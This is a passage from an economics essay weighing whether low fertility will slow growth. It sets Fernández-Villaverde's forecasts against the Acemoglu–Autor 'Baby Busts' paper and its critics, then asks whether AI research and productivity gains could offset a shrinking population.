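His most extreme example is Thailand. He told Thompson that if its fertility stayed at 0.8 for 200 years, its population would fall from 63 million to about 2 million, and the country would have to close 98% of its hospitals. He called this a "crazy forecast", since no country is likely to keep the same fertility for so long. (In fact, at that rate each generation is about 38% as large as the one before, which would leave well under a million people after 200 years.) Because hospitals need scale, he expects Thais would abandon most of the country, and he doesn't think AI could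 do much about it.

That is probably too pessimistic for hospitals. A hospital needs a large population to serve, largely because it has to pay staff however few patients arrive. It needs more than four doctors working 40-hour weeks to have one emergency doctor present at all hours. If the surrounding population falls by 40%, each remaining resident has to pay two-thirds more to keep those doctors. AI that read scans, kept records and helped one doctor cover several specialties would reduce that fixed cost, so a smaller town could keep its hospital. Surgeons would still need enough patients to maintain their skills, so some hospitals would close anyway.

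AI might make a pub cheaper to run, and a richer country could afford to subsidize it, so it might stay open with fewer customers. But people went there to see their neighbors, and neither AI nor a subsidy can replace neighbors who are gone.

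## How has his position been challenged?

Fernández-Villaverde expects AI to ease the problems of a shrinking workforce. Some economists think these problems correct themselves, because firms that can't find enough young workers invest in machines instead. The most ambitious test of this idea is *Baby Busts and Growth Booms* (2026), by the MIT economists Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel laureate, and David Autor, with Keelan Beirne and Andrew Scott. They cite Fernández-Villaverde's work on Japan only in passing, but they dispute the wider view, which he shares, that falling births and aging slow growth.

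### Do scarce workers lead to better machines?

The four economists assume that people start work at about 20, so a low birth rate in 1950 makes young workers scarce from 1970. They then ask whether countries with fewer births grew faster or slower after that. In simplified form, they estimate

growth after year t = common trend + β × (birth rate in year t − 20) + controls

Growth here means growth in GDP per working-age adult, defined as anyone from 20 to 70. The birth rate is the number of births per 100 people. The controls include a country's starting income and its numbers of younger and older workers. The study uses past births instead of current population because rich places attract migrants and keep people alive longer, which would make it hard to tell cause from effect.

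Across 107 countries, a birth rate one percentage point lower in 1950 was associated with GDP per working-age adult about 26% (23 log points) higher in 2020. That amounts to 0.46 percentage points of extra growth a year for fifty years. The effect is close to zero until the smaller generation reaches working age and then builds up, as one would expect if births affect growth through the workforce.

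They find a similar pattern in 722 local labor markets in the United States. Markets with a birth rate one point lower in 1940 had 15 log points more wage growth between 1960 and 2020, after adjusting for workers' age, sex, race and education.

The result for total GDP challenges Fernández-Villaverde more directly, because his worries about pensions and debt depend on total GDP. Acemoglu and colleagues calculate that a birth rate one point lower leaves a country with about 16% fewer working-age adults fifty years later. Labor earns about 60% of national income, so total GDP should be nearly 10% lower. In their data, however, countries with fewer workers seem to have produced about as much in total as they would have with more.

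Their explanation is labor-saving technology. In their model, a company designs machines that do the work of young people, and the effect on GDP of a 1% change in the number of young workers is

s × (1 − a/b)

The term s is the share of income that young workers earn, a measures how much an improvement in machines reduces the value of an extra young worker, and b measures how quickly the benefits of further technology diminish. Suppose s is 40% and a country loses 10% of its young workers. Without new technology, GDP falls by about 4%. If a equals b, new technology makes up the whole loss, and if a is one and a half times b, GDP rises by 2%. An economy can gain from losing workers in this model because the company that designs the machines keeps only part of their benefit, so it starts out designing too little technology.

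Acemoglu and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence for this mechanism is indirect. Countries with lower birth rates exported a larger share of high-tech goods and shifted their patents toward computing. Their total factor productivity, the output they got from given amounts of labor and capital, rose by an extra 15 log points over thirty years, more than enough to cover the missing 10%. The results for automation patents, which should be the closest measure of labor-saving technology, are statistically significant only in the first decade. Acemoglu and colleagues find little sign that schooling, women's employment or the move out of farming explains the growth instead.

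They also use deaths in the Second World War to separate the effects of aging from those of population decline. Military deaths removed mostly young men, while civilian deaths reduced the population at all ages. Across 31 countries, military deaths equal to 1% of the population were associated with income per person about 9 log points higher in 1985. Civilian deaths equal to 1% of the population were associated with income almost 4 log points lower, though that estimate is imprecise. They conclude that a shortage of young workers raises productivity, but a smaller population alone does not. The civilian result is hard to interpret because countries that lost many civilians also suffered bombing and occupation.

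### How strong is the evidence?

The economics blogger Noah Smith published a detailed critique in the summer of 2026. He points out that the result for countries weakens as the four economists add controls. When they control for education, urbanization and region together, the estimate falls from 23 log points to 4, with a standard error of 12. He suspects that countries with low birth rates in 1950 also had other advantages, such as better institutions, that the paper doesn't control for.

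The size of the estimate is another reason for caution. In 1950 the birth rate in the United States was 1.6 points lower than in Mexico, and Acemoglu and colleagues calculate that this gap explains about three-quarters of the difference in growth between the two countries from 1970 to 2020. It is hard to believe that birth rates mattered so much more than all the other differences between the two economies.

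Smith also objects that failing to find a loss of total GDP doesn't show that there wasn't one. The paper's fifty-year estimate for total GDP is almost exactly zero, but its margin of error is about 25 log points either way. The expected loss from fewer workers was about 10 log points, so the estimate is consistent with both a full offset and no offset. In the paper's more precise estimate, from two 25-year periods, total GDP was slightly higher where birth rates were lower. NBER's summary of the paper, *How Do Falling Birth Rates Affect Economic Growth?* (2026), more cautiously reports no statistically significant relationship.

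The American result holds up better. It falls by about half with all the controls but remains clearly different from zero. Smith objects that American cities aren't independent of each other. Talented people may have moved from Gary, Indiana, to Boston because the knowledge industries were there, which would have raised wages in Boston whatever its birth rate had been in 1940. Adjusting for college degrees removes only part of this effect, since many skills don't show up in a degree.

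He also notes a tension with Acemoglu's other work. In 2024 Acemoglu predicted that AI would raise total factor productivity by less than 0.53% over ten years. Labor-saving technology would have to raise it by much more than that to make up for missing workers.

### Ideas that all countries share

Even if the estimates are right, they provide little evidence about Fernández-Villaverde's worry that fewer people will find fewer ideas. If the world's researchers made fewer discoveries and every country lost half a point of growth a year, the common trend in the equation above would fall by half a point and β wouldn't change. Comparing countries can show whether one with fewer births does better or worse than its neighbors, but it can't detect a shortage of ideas that affects them all. The same is true of comparing American cities, which share ideas even more easily.

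Acemoglu and colleagues write that their results are inconsistent with models in which larger populations drive growth. That is a fair conclusion about models in which each country depends on its own inventors, but it doesn't follow for Jones's model, in which growth depends on the whole world's research effort. The world's population roughly tripled between 1950 and 2020, so the period contains no example of the worldwide decline Jones describes.

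The labor-scarcity argument may also weaken once a population has been shrinking for a long time. If fertility stays low and steady, the population keeps shrinking but eventually stops aging, so young workers no longer become scarcer relative to older ones. In the paper's own model, designing a technology costs the same however many people use it, so if the whole economy shrinks evenly, the company designs less technology. Smith similarly says that people are customers as well as workers, and that firms buy machines only if someone will buy what they make.

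### Fernández-Villaverde's reply

Fernández-Villaverde has responded to the paper, and Smith quotes him at length. His main objection is that the data contain nothing like today's fertility rates. At 1.56 children per woman, each generation is 76% as large as the last, and about 40% of the population is left after a century. At 0.75, each generation is 37% as large, and only 3.5% is left. Both count as low fertility in a regression, but he calls them "qualitatively different regimes".

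The century-long figures assume that fertility never recovers, and he has called a similar projection for Thailand crazy. But his objection doesn't depend on a whole century, because after one generation a country with a fertility rate of 0.75 has half as many births as a country at 1.56. The paper's estimates also stop with people born in 1980. The effect was as strong for them as for people born in 1960, so it showed no sign of fading as birth rates fell. Still, most of the countries in the data had growing workforces throughout, so the paper mainly compares faster growth with slower growth.

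Smith cites a 2025 paper by the economist Fumio Hayashi as evidence that the relationship does change. Hayashi found that countries above replacement level seem to benefit from lower birth rates, while countries already below it do worse when birth rates fall further. Acemoglu and colleagues reply that his findings depend on the exact sample and method. The dispute is hard to settle because few countries have been far below replacement for long.

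The four economists largely accept the point about the future, writing that the coming changes, especially in China, are faster than anything in their data. According to MIT's *Why falling birth rates haven’t slowed economic growth* (2026), China's working-age population may fall from a peak of 1 billion to around 300 million by 2100, and technology may respond differently in the age of AI.

Acemoglu (2026) returned to the subject in November in a TIME essay, *The Silver Linings Of an Aging World*. He disputes alarm about aging in general and quotes the International Monetary Fund's warning that output is "bound to fall" where workers become scarce. He argues that countries need to invest in technology and adapt their institutions to longer lives. This makes the remedy sound less automatic than it does in the paper, and brings him closer to Fernández-Villaverde, who also expects technology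 to help countries that adjust.

### What low fertility might cost Americans

In *How Much Would Continued Low Fertility Affect the US Standard of Living?*, Brown University economist David Weil (2026) examines how consumption per person, adjusted for age, would change if American fertility stayed below replacement. He concludes that the effect is "likely to be negative but small" and would arrive only after a long adjustment. He is writing about low fertility in general, not Fernández-Villaverde's forecasts in particular.

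Weil includes slower technical progress among the costs of low fertility, along with support for the elderly and public debt. He also counts effects that Fernández-Villaverde's growth accounting leaves out. One is that a workforce that grows more slowly needs less new equipment. If a country's capital is worth three years of GDP, each percentage-point drop in workforce growth lets it invest about 3% of GDP less while keeping capital per worker the same, and people can consume the difference. Fewer births also mean fewer children to support. Weil finds that raising fertility back to replacement would lower living standards for several decades, because the extra children would need food, care and schooling long before they started work.

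A small effect on living standards is consistent with Jones's model, which implies a loss of about 6% after fifty years. This result may apply less to South Korea or Thailand, where fertility is far below the American rate. It also does not solve the problem of paying pensions and debts out of total GDP.

The demographers Guillaume Marois and Wolfgang Lutz and the economist Adair Turner go further than Weil. They argue that low fertility may bring economic benefits, as Nater (2026) reports in *Experts* for the advocacy group Population Connection.

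### Is AI moving too fast for long forecasts?

A different objection is that nobody can say much about an economy 50 or 200 years from now when AI is changing so quickly. This objection is stronger against some of Fernández-Villaverde's claims than others. Everyone who will turn 20 before the end of 2046 has already been born, so apart from migration and deaths, the number of young workers over the next two decades is known, though AI could change how much they produce. The objection is much stronger against claims about how many ideas people will find by 2100, which depend on people still doing the research. It is weakest against his argument about communities, since he thinks AI can't replace lost neighbors however capable it becomes.

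Some writers share his concern about population but give technology more weight than he does. Smith (2026), in *Humanity was hitting a wall before AI came*, describes returning to a fashionable Tokyo neighborhood and finding it full of gray-haired people. Japan had four or five people of working age for everyone over 65 in the 1990s, and only two by 2023. Smith presents AI as a gamble in his subtitle, "We had to roll the dice one more time." James Pethokoukis, a policy writer at AEI, makes a more general case for technology in his 2023 book *The Conservative Futurist*. He blames slow growth since the 1970s partly on policies and attitudes that held technology back, which a country could change.

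The strongest evidence that AI can do research comes from mathematics. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026), djbinder, a writer on the online forum LessWrong, ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. Mathematicians and AI systems resolved 32 of the top 100 in the previous six months, more than in all the years from 1992 to 2025 combined. The earlier record was four in a year, so the new pace was 16 times as fast. Counterexamples, which might be easier to find than proofs, made up a fifth of AI's results among the top 300 problems, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade.

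Mathematics is close to the best case for AI because it needs no laboratory and others can check a proof. Six months is also too short to show how long this pace can last, particularly if the remaining problems are harder. But these results are hard to reconcile with a forecast in which the supply of ideas depends only on the number of people.

Research usually involves deciding what to try as well as solving problems that others have posed. In September 2025 Jones expected AI to need about five more years to learn to ask the right questions. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026) tested something close to this skill by giving Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 eight open-ended tasks in AI research. Claude designed experiments, which a fixed coding agent ran, and drew conclusions from the results. It used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best of 24 human experts on each task,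 and the efficiency of AI models on this test had doubled about every three months since December 2025.

The researchers had set the tasks, so the model chose experiments but did not decide which questions were worth asking. Choosing experiments well still makes a bottleneck less severe. When a project is split evenly between analysis and laboratory work, instant analysis only doubles the number of projects researchers can finish. If AI also chose experiments well enough to cut laboratory time by a factor of 2.3, they could finish about 4.6 times as many as without AI. Nobody has shown that the result carries over from computing experiments to physical ones, but the gain would be large compared with the effect of population decline, which at 1% a year takes about 70 years to halve the number of researchers.

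### Where the gains get stuck

Software shows how much of such a gain can disappear before it reaches users. The researchers Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads did not rise to match. MIT Sloan reported their study in September 2026 in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*

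If programmers write code 2.8 times as fast but release only 1.3 times as much software, then coding made up roughly 36% of the work behind each release, assuming the rest takes as long as before. Even instant coding would then raise releases by only about 56%. To get beyond that, AI would have to speed up testing, reviewing and planning too, which it may well do. The downloads are a harder problem, because more software adds little to living standards if nobody wants it.

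National statistics show no acceleration in productivity growth yet. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in November that output per hour in American businesses outside farming was 2.1% higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, at the low end of the range of growth rates over the past two years. That is about the long-run average, and well short of the 4% needed for 3% economic growth with a shrinking workforce. Most of the mathematical results are only months old and could hardly have affected productivity by then. Growth of 2.1% would also fit Jones's worst case, so the figure alone can't show whether AI is adding little or preventing a slowdown.
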